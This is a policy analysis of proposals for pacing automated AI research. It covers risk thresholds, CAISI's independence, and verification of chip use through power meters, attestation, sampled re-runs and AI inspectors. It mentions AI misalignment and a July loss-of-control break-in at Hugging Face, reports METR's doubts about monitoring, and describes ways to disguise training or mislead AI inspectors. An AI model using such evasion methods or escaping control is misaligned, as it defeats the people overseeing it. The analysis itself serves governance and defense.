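IFP lists example thresholds in a note, "illustratively and not as actual proposals for thresholds", but they are still the best indication of what the guidelines might contain.

| Type | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Models improve faster than a set rate, for example on reasoning tests that they have not yet mastered |
| Cyber | An AI system develops computationally efficient attacks that work against a major, widely used encryption system, such as RSA or AES |
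| Biology | Someone uses an AI system to design and manufacture an effective biological weapon that costs less than a set amount to produce with commercially available equipment |
| Misalignment | A company's internal tests reach a set result, or one or more incidents cause a set amount of harm within a set period |

Three of the four lack a number, so somebody would have to choose one. That would be difficult even for the pace of progress, the one most directly relevant to automated research. Suppose CAISI set the threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October was about double, but the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the company had crossed the threshold. The guidelines would need a rule for these cases, such as treating a threshold as crossed unless the company can show otherwise.

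The biological example has a more serious problem because, read literally, it would take effect only after someone had made a weapon. A useful threshold would come much earlier, for instance when a model could guide people without special training through the hardest steps, in a controlled test with harmless materials.

### Did the December cryptography discovery cross the cyber threshold?

A case like IFP's cyber example has already occurred. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

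AI systems found the weaknesses, which meets the first part of the threshold. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the affected algorithms are in real use and judged the discovery new and valid, according to The Record. The public can't tell whether any of the attacks is computationally efficient, or whether any works against a *major* encryption system.

A real mathematical weakness in a code can still be useless to an attacker. Suppose a code is meant to take 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break, and an AI finds a way to do it in 2<sup>100</sup>. The new attack is about 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. If the attack took 2<sup>70</sup> steps, the same machine would finish in about 20 minutes. Both results would count as weaknesses, but only the second would clearly cross IFP's threshold.

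The available evidence suggests this discovery is closer to the first case. Both companies and the British agency saw no immediate threat to the public. Bloomingbit, a financial news site, cited a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Other evidence points to a more serious problem. Both companies moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, replace RSA and other methods that let strangers set up a secure connection or sign a message, but not AES, which scrambles the data itself. This suggests that the affected algorithms are probably among the older methods for connections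 and signatures.

On the public evidence, the discovery probably did not cross the threshold, but the government may know enough to reach a different answer. This is a good reason to let a public body decide confidently in secret cases and announce its decision without revealing the method.

If CAISI had decided that the threshold was crossed, IFP's guidelines would have called for officials to consider moving people and chips away from automated AI research. The obvious use for those resources would be replacing vulnerable encryption, which is slow because it involves so many separate systems. The guidelines would also have specified in advance who makes the decision, how quickly, and whether the companies may keep using the models that made the discovery to build the next generation.

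The companies did much of what was sensible without any guidelines. They warned the government, kept the methods secret and started to fix their own systems. Slowing AI research would not have removed existing weaknesses, although it might have given defenders more time before the next discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately and others may soon do the same, so a slowdown at only one company would have achieved little.

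### Why a misalignment threshold is harder

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. IFP suggests basing a threshold for misalignment on companies' own tests or on the harm from actual incidents. A review METR published on 20 October 2026 shows a problem with relying on the tests.

METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than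 the public evidence suggested.

A threshold tied to those tests could therefore be crossed without anyone noticing. METR's reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable, because it is based mainly on their limited capabilities.

Basing thresholds on incidents instead avoids the need to trust a test, but it means waiting for harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a clear loss of control that did limited damage. It would not have met a threshold based on deaths or billions of dollars in losses, even though it was the kind of warning that should trigger the guidelines.

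A better rule would combine a capability threshold with a duty to provide evidence. Once a model could do serious damage if it were misaligned, its developer would have to give outside experts good evidence that it was safe before letting it run research with little supervision. Weak tests would then count against going ahead. But nobody may be able to provide such evidence yet, so the rule could stop some useful research on models that are safe.

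### Objections to relying on CAISI

CAISI could become too close to the companies it evaluates. It has to recruit from them to get the expertise it needs, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. IFP would add to these ties by placing staff inside the companies, paying the companies through contracts and having them help write guidelines. Critics quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, already worry that officials could soften the center's findings to suit the industry. CAISI would know too little to be useful if it cut the ties altogether, but rotating staff between companies and publishing the contracts would reduce the risk.

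The greater danger now is that a president will interfere with CAISI. The White House has already removed a director and stopped the center's reports. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money. IFP wanted a direct line so that CAISI could advise senior officials, but those officials could also use it to give CAISI instructions. IFP's proposal would be much safer if CAISI also had a legal duty to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details.

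A president could also use the center against particular companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the June order, by giving government a role in choosing early users, could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had recently labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is fighting in court. With staff inside companies and a say over export controls, the center would give a hostile administration more ways to apply pressure.

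A law could define CAISI's duties and make it harder for one administration to shut the center down, but it could not force a president to follow CAISI's advice.

Thresholds can also be changed once someone reaches them. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to argue that the test was flawed or the wording unclear, and officials who want to stay ahead of China may agree. People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. IFP makes thresholds easier to change by saying that nobody has to follow the guidelines exactly. The guidelines need some flexibility because early thresholds will contain mistakes. To keep companies from abusing that flexibility, the guidelines should name the person who decides and require a published reason for any change made after a model has come close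 to a threshold.

### A joint select committee instead

A rival proposal would have Congress set up a joint select committee on AI, with members from both chambers. Congress could create it by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature, and could give it subpoena power. A president could not fire its leaders or stop it from publishing. The committee could also bring together work now divided among several committees, including the House committees on Science and on Energy and Commerce.

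The committee would be much better protected from the White House than CAISI, but it could not do CAISI's job because it would have no laboratory for testing models and would need years to build a comparable technical staff. Existing committees would also resist giving up their authority. The two bodies would work better together. If CAISI had to send its full findings to such a committee, the White House could no longer hide them by ending publication.

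### The five criteria

Recommendation 3 does well on cost and usefulness. A center that can test models for hacking ability and check Chinese models for hidden flaws would be worth $84 million a year even if AI research never became fully automated. It would not slow the use of existing AI or restrict research. The recommendation is weak on the fifth criterion because CAISI would gain influence, even though it isn't a new regulator, and events since April show how easily a president can redirect it.

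Clear roles for agencies cost almost nothing, so Recommendation 4 passes the third criterion. Whether it passes the fifth depends on who gets the leading role and how much of the work is public. Recommendation 5 would provide useful warnings about China whatever happens to AI research, though its cost is secret. It would also bring intelligence agencies into closer contact with American companies, and IFP doesn't propose limits on how the agencies could use the information they learned.

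Recommendation 6 fits the first criterion better than almost any other recommendation, because its thresholds would single out the most dangerous research. The guidelines would also cost little to write. The recommendation does worse on the fourth criterion, because the guidelines would be voluntary, and it would meet the fifth only if CAISI consulted more widely. IFP lists only AI companies, their suppliers and professional evaluators as contributors. The list should also include public-interest groups and smaller developers, who have less reason to favor the thresholds that the largest companies would like.

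## Checking how AI chips are used

An agreement between rivals on thresholds for dangerous research would mean little if neither side could check whether the other was complying. IFP's recommendations 7 to 12 are meant to speed up work on compute verification, which would make such checks possible. Experiments since September suggest that inspectors can distinguish training a model from running a finished one by measuring a chip's electricity use. Nobody has shown that this works in a real data center, and some of the limits that matter most for pacing may be impossible to verify.

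### Why restraint needs checks

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and uses a model of two firms racing toward a possible disaster to explain the difficulty.

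Each firm improves its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. Its profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears when both firms stop.

In one version, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. If both race, each firm's profits grow at only 0.25. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.4 per unit of time. Both firms would gain by stopping together, since 0.4 is more than 0.25. But if only one stops, the other gains by continuing, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. Perfect information doesn't solve this, because each firm could watch the other stop and still prefer to continue. They would need an agreement that penalizes cheating, which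 requires a way to detect it.

Once the risk passes 0.5, neither firm wants to continue if the other has stopped, so each needs reassurance that the other will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms see each other's actions immediately, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's actions slowly enough, however, both may race until disaster strikes.

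They then add distrust. Each firm might be a reckless one that never stops, and its rival can't tell. When the danger is already high enough for rational firms to want a joint stop, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- **Low trust:** both firms always race, and disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust:** both may stop immediately or both may race to disaster, and either outcome is stable.
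- **High trust:** two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the chance of it falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

When firms trust each other only moderately, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can at first undermine a plan to stop together, because it makes waiting for confirmation less risky. In one worked case, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, and disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average if the race continued. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 units on average to notice that its rival has stopped, both may still stop at once. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would notice and follow soon enough.

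The model leaves out treaties, penalties and any way to restart, so it offers little evidence about what happens when inspectors catch a breach and trigger a punishment. It is still a good reason not to assume that slow or patchy monitoring is better than none.

IFP draws its argument from nuclear arms control, where governments often wouldn't sign limits they couldn't check. The Pentagon research agency ARPA, now DARPA, ran Project Vela to verify that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests. An AI agreement would probably also cover only what governments can check. With today's tools, IFP expects that governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers,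 so an agreement on "pacing" AI development could end up pausing it.

### Four kinds of check

| Approach | What it could establish | What the inspector learns | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters on data centers | The broad type of work, such as training | Electricity use over time | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Secure functions on chips | Which software a chip ran | A signed report | Limited versions in current chips |
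| Re-running a sample of the work | Whether declared jobs were what the operator claimed | Whether the results match | Immature, with a prototype of a related cryptographic method |
| Trusted AI inspectors | Whether the content of the work broke a rule | A short answer | Early research |

IFP does not estimate what any of these would cost to deploy.

### Meters on data centers

To train a large model, thousands of chips calculate at high power, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. The building's electricity use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Running a finished model for users, known as *inference*, usually has no such steady beat because the mix of requests keeps changing. A check would have three steps:

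1. Inspectors attach a meter to a power cable and keep it out of the operator's control.
2. Software compares the readings with known patterns of training and inference, or with recordings of the work that the operator has declared.
3. If the readings don't fit, inspectors ask for an explanation or visit the site.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without being trained on them. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the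 model. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss a new method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this problem by recording only the permitted work and flagging everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

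That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large facility. If inspectors monitored 100,000 chips separately, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a real system would clearly need to combine evidence from many chips. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since harmless non-AI work can trigger it too. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

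His method depends heavily on the original recordings. If they are incomplete or the operator has tampered with them, the monitor can fail to detect training. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made, repeat them over several days and regularly test the monitor by running training themselves.

A single meter for a whole building would be much more practical than one on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest operator would face about three false alarms daily. Combining the evidence from a full day cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day.

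Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested was very effective against the meter. In its best form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this kind of disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Someone willing to use that much extra computing could still escape detection in some cases, and other disguises might work better.

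These results are encouraging, but they come from single chips or simulated buildings. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility because that data is proprietary. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also have a regular rhythm.

Meters are much worse at measuring the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that if power readings were the only check, hidden work could equal 116% of a machine's declared capacity in the worst case. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions, could cut this to 5.9%. Enforcing a limit on the total computing used for training would therefore require other checks besides meters.

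A slow meter on the whole building should reveal much less confidential information than a fast probe on one chip, which is another reason to prefer the slow meter where it works. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers recovered model weights and users' text from chips' physical signals.

### Secure functions on chips

Some AI chips can already report securely on the code they run. IFP's example is Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which it thinks chipmakers could make much stronger. This kind of check normally works as follows:

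1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software on it.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key.
4. The inspector confirms that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to approved software.

The inspector sees the signed report but not the model or its data. The report can show how chips are used much more precisely than a power meter can. A related function reports a chip's location, which matters mainly for export controls.

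The weakness is that the operator has the chip, so a government with skilled engineers could try to extract the key or alter the chip. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer. Existing functions should cost little to use, but stronger ones may require new designs, which would leave out chips already installed. Kimpson and colleagues state that tamper-resistant systems for monitoring a chip's activity from within do not exist yet.

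Commercial demand may help develop the technology for checking how AI chips are used. In August, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells secure computing, announced TRACE, a standard format for hardware-backed records of which software ran and which rules governed it. OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel and others. Businesses want such records to show that AI agents followed their policies. That is easier than convincing a rival government, so TRACE is only weak evidence that the technology is ready for treaties.

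### Re-running a sample of the work

IFP compares this method to a tax audit, in which the chance of an inspection discourages cheating even though nobody examines every receipt. The steps would be:

1. The operator records every job and gives the inspector a sealed digital fingerprint of its code, data and results, so that it can't change them later.
2. The inspector picks jobs at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust runs those jobs again.
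4. The inspector learns only whether the results match.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the jobs break the rules and the inspector re-runs *n* of them. The chance that one randomly chosen job is clean is 1 − *f*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of jobs break the rules, re-running 300 jobs gives a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. If only 0.1% do, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. The number of checks needed depends on the share of rule-breaking jobs and hardly at all on the size of the data center. For a data center that runs a million similar jobs, 300 checks would use 0.03% of its computing.

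The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The operator has declared every job.
- It can't predict or influence which jobs the inspector will choose.
- Re-running a bad job always reveals the violation. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would give a 78% chance in the first example, not 95%.
- Violations are spread over many jobs. One enormous training run recorded as a single job would probably escape, so inspectors should choose jobs in proportion to the computing they use.

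The first assumption is the most doubtful, which is why sampling works best alongside meters. Building a computer that both sides trust is also hard, because it needs temporary access to model weights and private data, even though the inspector doesn't. The same job can also give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison has to allow for small differences and still detect cheating.

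Cryptography could remove the need for a trusted computer. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

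Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That makes proving every answer impractical, but an operator could prove a random sample. Proofs for 1% of answers would need about 72% as much chip time as running the whole service, and proofs for 0.1% about 7%. FlashProve also covers only inference, and a valid proof doesn't show that the operator's other chips were idle.

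### Trusted AI inspectors

The most ambitious of the four ideas is to have an AI system read confidential material that neither side could let the other's people see. Both sides would first agree on the system and the question. The system would then examine code and records inside the inspected party's facility, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and lose its memory of everything else.

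Such an inspector could judge what the work was for, which a power meter can't. It might recognize that what a company called a safety project was an attempt to improve its models' research skills. The inspector's answer would disclose very little, and running it should cost little compared with training a frontier model.

But the operator could plant material to mislead the AI inspector. IFP expects "a constant cat-and-mouse game" and recommends combining several methods and comparing their results. The inspector would also need secure hardware, because otherwise neither side could be sure that nobody had altered it or that its memory had been erased. Both governments would also have to trust the same model, but METR doubts that Anthropic's own tests would reveal a dangerous one. AI inspectors are therefore promising for finding suspicious work for people to examine, but they aren't ready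 to determine whether a country has broken a treaty.

### Undeclared data centers

All four methods fail if a country hides a large data center. In Recommendation 12, IFP asks US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images, infrared sensors and records of the chip supply chain.

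Inspectors can use supply-chain records as a simple check on what a country declares. If a country has obtained a million advanced chips but declared data centers containing only 700,000, inspectors need an explanation for the other 300,000. Better records of chip sales, which IFP recommends separately, would make this check more accurate for American chips but would help less with chips that China makes itself.

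IFP compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison holds for large facilities, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Small groups of chips in ordinary buildings would be much harder to find. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared facility could be before it made an agreement worthless, which IFP doesn't specify.

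This recommendation also covers the possibility that an agreement comes before the other tools are ready. The United States would then have to rely mostly on its own intelligence, which it might be unable to show the other side when accusing it of cheating.

### How IFP would develop the tools

Under Recommendation 7, CAISI and industry would jointly lead AIVEC. The consortium would decide what an agreement might need to verify and by when, fund technical teams, and advise diplomats. IFP says philanthropists could set up the consortium without the government, but it prefers government involvement because rival companies might otherwise refuse to work together, and because officials know which limits they might want to negotiate.

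Recommendation 8 is for shared testbeds, where researchers could install verification tools on real hardware and try to break them. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for this work would cost tens of millions of dollars and hopes companies will donate equipment.

Recommendation 9 proposes two kinds of prizes, funded mainly by philanthropy. The smaller prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying AI training despite tampering or reducing the computing that cryptographic proofs require. A 2010 law already lets federal agencies run competitions with private money. As a precedent, IFP cites ZPrize, an industry competition that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category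 reached 150 times. An 11-fold improvement would cut the computing FlashProve needs from 72 times the normal amount to between six and seven times. That would still be too much to check every answer, but checking a sample would take far less computing.

The larger competition, a "grand challenge", would work like a war game:

1. Judges choose teams from national AI institutes, companies and other groups.
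2. Each team gets a small cluster that uses less than a megawatt of power, and a budget for building verification tools.
3. The teams sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not train them.
4. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, and to teams that prove another team cheated.

The proposed competition is one of the best ideas in the group. Inventors often overestimate the security of their own designs, and the competition would pay other people to find the flaws. IFP admits that the competitors could not match the skill of a major intelligence service.

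Under Recommendation 10, AIVEC would coordinate a pilot data center that combines the tools at an acceptable cost, and intelligence agencies would look for ways around them. IFP doesn't give a cost figure and expects to need several attempts.

In recommendation 11, IFP asks DARPA to build complete prototypes, as its predecessor did with Vela, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund the underlying science. The NSF could use its X-Labs program, which has $1.5 billion over ten years for all its subjects, so Congress wouldn't need to provide new money. IFP says the NSF should leave the funding to philanthropists if they are willing to pay.

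The field may be shorter of people than of money. IFP says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary on the website of the research group FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers came to a single meeting on the subject in May. The two figures are compatible because the meeting also covered related fields such as secure computing and cryptography. IFP's prizes would be most likely to attract new recruits from those fields.

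### What had started by December 2026

AIVEC and its prizes do not appear to have started by early December. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already has an AI Consortium that could be a starting point. One of the consortium's groups works on testing whether AI systems meet their design requirements, but that is a different problem from checking how someone uses chips.

Private groups have moved faster. Both H200 experiments used a chip and sensors that Amodo Design, a hardware company, makes available to researchers. Two useful studies came from this one shared chip, which is good evidence for IFP's view that a lack of access to hardware is holding the field back. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from industry, universities and think tanks. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field's growth.

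Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger plan. Lucid, which is also developing a version of the grand challenge, would add verification tools to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. An independent institute would attack the tools without showing Lucid its test plan beforehand, and the results would be made public even if the tools failed. This is close to what IFP wants from a testbed, though a frontier data center has far more than 16 chips.

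### Will the tools be ready in time?

IFP says most of the promising technologies don't have working prototypes yet, and doesn't estimate when they will be ready. A secure chip would have to be designed, manufactured and installed in large numbers, which could easily take until after March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Meters are the most likely to be ready first because they can go into existing buildings.

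*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States should not wait, and that the government could make American companies slow down now with "essentially no further preparation". Auditors with extensive access to the companies would enforce the rules. One proposal would reserve 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training.

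Within one country, courts and auditors can do much of the work of checking how AI chips are used. Verification technology matters much more between countries, where no court can order an inspection. Auditors in American companies could still try out the meters and sampling methods first, to show whether the tools work before a treaty depends on them.

### Limits that may be impossible to verify

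Most of the recent experiments test ways to tell training from inference, but that distinction is a poor way to identify automated AI research. A company that automates its research runs many AI agents, and running an agent is inference. A meter can't show whether those agents are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. An agreement to stop all training would be easier to check, but it would also stop much of the safety research that IFP wants to encourage.

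IFP partly recognizes this. One possible rule would allow reinforcement learning, a type of training, only for making models better aligned. IFP says in a note that such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle". If so, a company could escape IFP's version of pacing by relabeling dangerous research as safety work.

Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing, so that auditors would check that the work was published and wouldn't have to judge its purpose. A company would have little reason to disguise valuable research as safety work if its competitors could then copy it. The rule wouldn't suit safety research that is dangerous to publish, but it is more practical than trying to verify intentions.

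### Distrust and surveillance

China may not trust verification tools that the US government helped to create. IFP acknowledges this and says other governments should ideally take part, or at least be able to see the work, but it decides that speed matters more. That is reasonable for early experiments but not for the final tools, because American equipment is no use if China refuses to install it. Publishing the designs would help, since each side could then build and inspect its own copy. Anthropic has already published FlashProve's code.

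The same tools could also be used for surveillance. A government that can check whether a company is training a model might use that ability against companies it dislikes, or against users who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Cloud companies could monitor their customers more closely. IFP wants privacy protections built into the tools, but these protect people only while the rules for using the tools stay narrow. Any law that required verification should limit it to very large facilities and ban the use of the data collected for other purposes.

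### The five criteria

These recommendations do best on the fourth criterion because their purpose is to let a cautious company or country hold back without trusting a less cautious one. A voluntary slowdown requires that trust. But checks help only if breaches have consequences, and IFP leaves those consequences to future agreements.

None of the six recommendations restricts research or slows the use of existing AI, so they also satisfy the first two criteria. Some of the tools could speed up adoption. A customer could use a proof like FlashProve's to confirm that a company had supplied the model it advertised, and an outside tester could confirm that the model offered to the public was the one it had examined. IFP adds that companies could verify that none of them was training on dangerous virology data. These benefits don't depend on automated research becoming dangerous.

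The prizes and testbeds therefore easily meet the third criterion. The best testbed would cost tens of millions of dollars, less than IFP's proposed annual budget for CAISI. The pilot data center is harder to judge without a price, and AIVEC should wait for results from the testbeds before building it. The cost of the intelligence work is unknown, but the work would also help the government enforce export controls.

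AIVEC formally meets the fifth criterion because it would not be a regulator. Through it, though, the largest AI companies and the government would design checks that smaller competitors might later have to pass. Independent researchers and smaller companies should have seats on it, and people with no stake in the tools should run the tests.

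## Defenses against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens

Recommendations 13 and 14 ask the government to spend more on cybersecurity and on protection against biological attacks. IFP argues that a country with better defenses could tolerate more capable AI before having to slow AI research. These defenses would be useful even if AI research were never fully automated, because hackers and epidemics already do great damage.

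### How much time defenses could buy

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. If hospitals can repair those flaws within days, officials may be able to allow the model's release. If repairs take a year, officials may have to restrict the model or slow work on its successor.

IFP estimates that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months, which gives a rough way to calculate how long a defense would delay attackers. A measure that doubled the ability an attacker needed would delay them by five months, and a tenfold increase would delay them by about 17. If automated research made AI progress twice as fast, these delays would be half as long. Hacking ability isn't really a single scale, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that removing a whole class of flaws would help much more than making attacks somewhat harder.

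Restricting American models also gives only temporary protection, because other developers catch up. In August, IFP forecast that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Chinese and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) have historically trailed the best American ones by about eight months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, so the same lag would put a comparable model in December.

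The forecast is unconfirmed with less than four weeks of the year left. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the American ones. They include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model in August, and GLM-5.3, which the safety group Apollo Research studied in October. No public test appears to show that either matches Mythos at hacking, although a Chinese agency could have a model that does without announcing it.

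An average lag is a weak basis for such a precise date, especially since Mythos was an unusual jump in one skill. A six-month lag in hacking would put the date in October 2026, and a twelve-month lag would put it in April 2027. A delay of a few months would hardly change the case for preparing.

Whether the developer publishes the weights matters more, and IFP doesn't know if it will. If it does, anyone who can pay for the computing will have those hacking abilities permanently. IFP's two largest cyber projects would take at least three years, so they could not have met its four-month deadline. Only quicker measures, such as giving defenders early access to new models, could have helped by then.

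### Operation Patchlight

Most commercial software includes open-source code, which volunteers often maintain with little funding. One attacker can make millions from a single flaw, but the benefits of fixing it are spread across everyone who uses the code, so nobody has enough reason to pay for the repair.

The Institute for Progress's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) proposes spending $2.4 billion over three years to correct this. Nonprofits would receive $1.4 billion to use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code, with $100 million in late 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would go to companies and nonprofits that build AI tools for the people who run computer systems at hospitals, power plants and other critical infrastructure. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap access to their models for five years. This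 would cost them less than that, since they normally sell access at a profit.

The schedule has already slipped, since IFP was still proposing the project in August 2026.

The tools for hospitals and power plants matter as much as the search for flaws. The proposal says that hospitals take an average of 491 days (about 16 months) to apply critical security updates to their equipment, which is twice the lag between American and Chinese models. A flaw that Mythos found and a developer fixed in April 2026 would remain on the average hospital device until August 2027. IFP wants each administrator to have an AI assistant that suggests how to install an update without breaking anything else.

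AI companies have started their own smaller versions of the project. Fry's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so that they can find flaws before attackers do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month and later took in about 150 more organizations. But by early June, Glasswing had told open-source maintainers about only 1,596 flaws, and they had fixed 97 (6%).

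OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Under one of its programs, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits work full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. They both report flaws and write the fixes. In the first week they submitted 64 changes, and maintainers accepted 37, according to TheNote's *Introducing Patch the Planet*.

Some of those changes were new tests, so the acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's 6%. The rate still suggests that maintainers need finished repairs more than longer lists of problems. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI-written reports usually identify a real bug but almost always misunderstand the project's security model. Trail of Bits has an interest in publicizing this complaint, but Glasswing's backlog supports the same conclusion. Patchlight's money for human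 reviewers may therefore be more useful than its money for finding flaws.

### The PHP emergency

An incident in October 2026 showed how AI can help both attackers and defenders. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws to its developers. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported.

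Without the audits, attackers might have found the flaws first. But news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks. This is encouraging, though PHP was a favorable case for defenders because it had worldwide attention and websites are much easier to update than medical devices. The vulnerable encryption behind the December announcement will take much longer to replace.

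### The Great Refactor

Much old software is written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Attackers use such mistakes to crash systems or run their own code. These mistakes account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to the Institute for Progress's *The Great Refactor* (2025). Rust, a newer language, checks a program's memory use before the program runs and rejects most of these mistakes.

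The proposal would create a temporary nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. Its staff would:

1. choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and good existing tests;
2. have AI translate them;
3. check that the old and new versions behave identically, with experts reviewing the result;
4. help maintainers and users switch.

This would cost about $100 million over five years. The government would pay $50–75 million of that and industry much of the rest.

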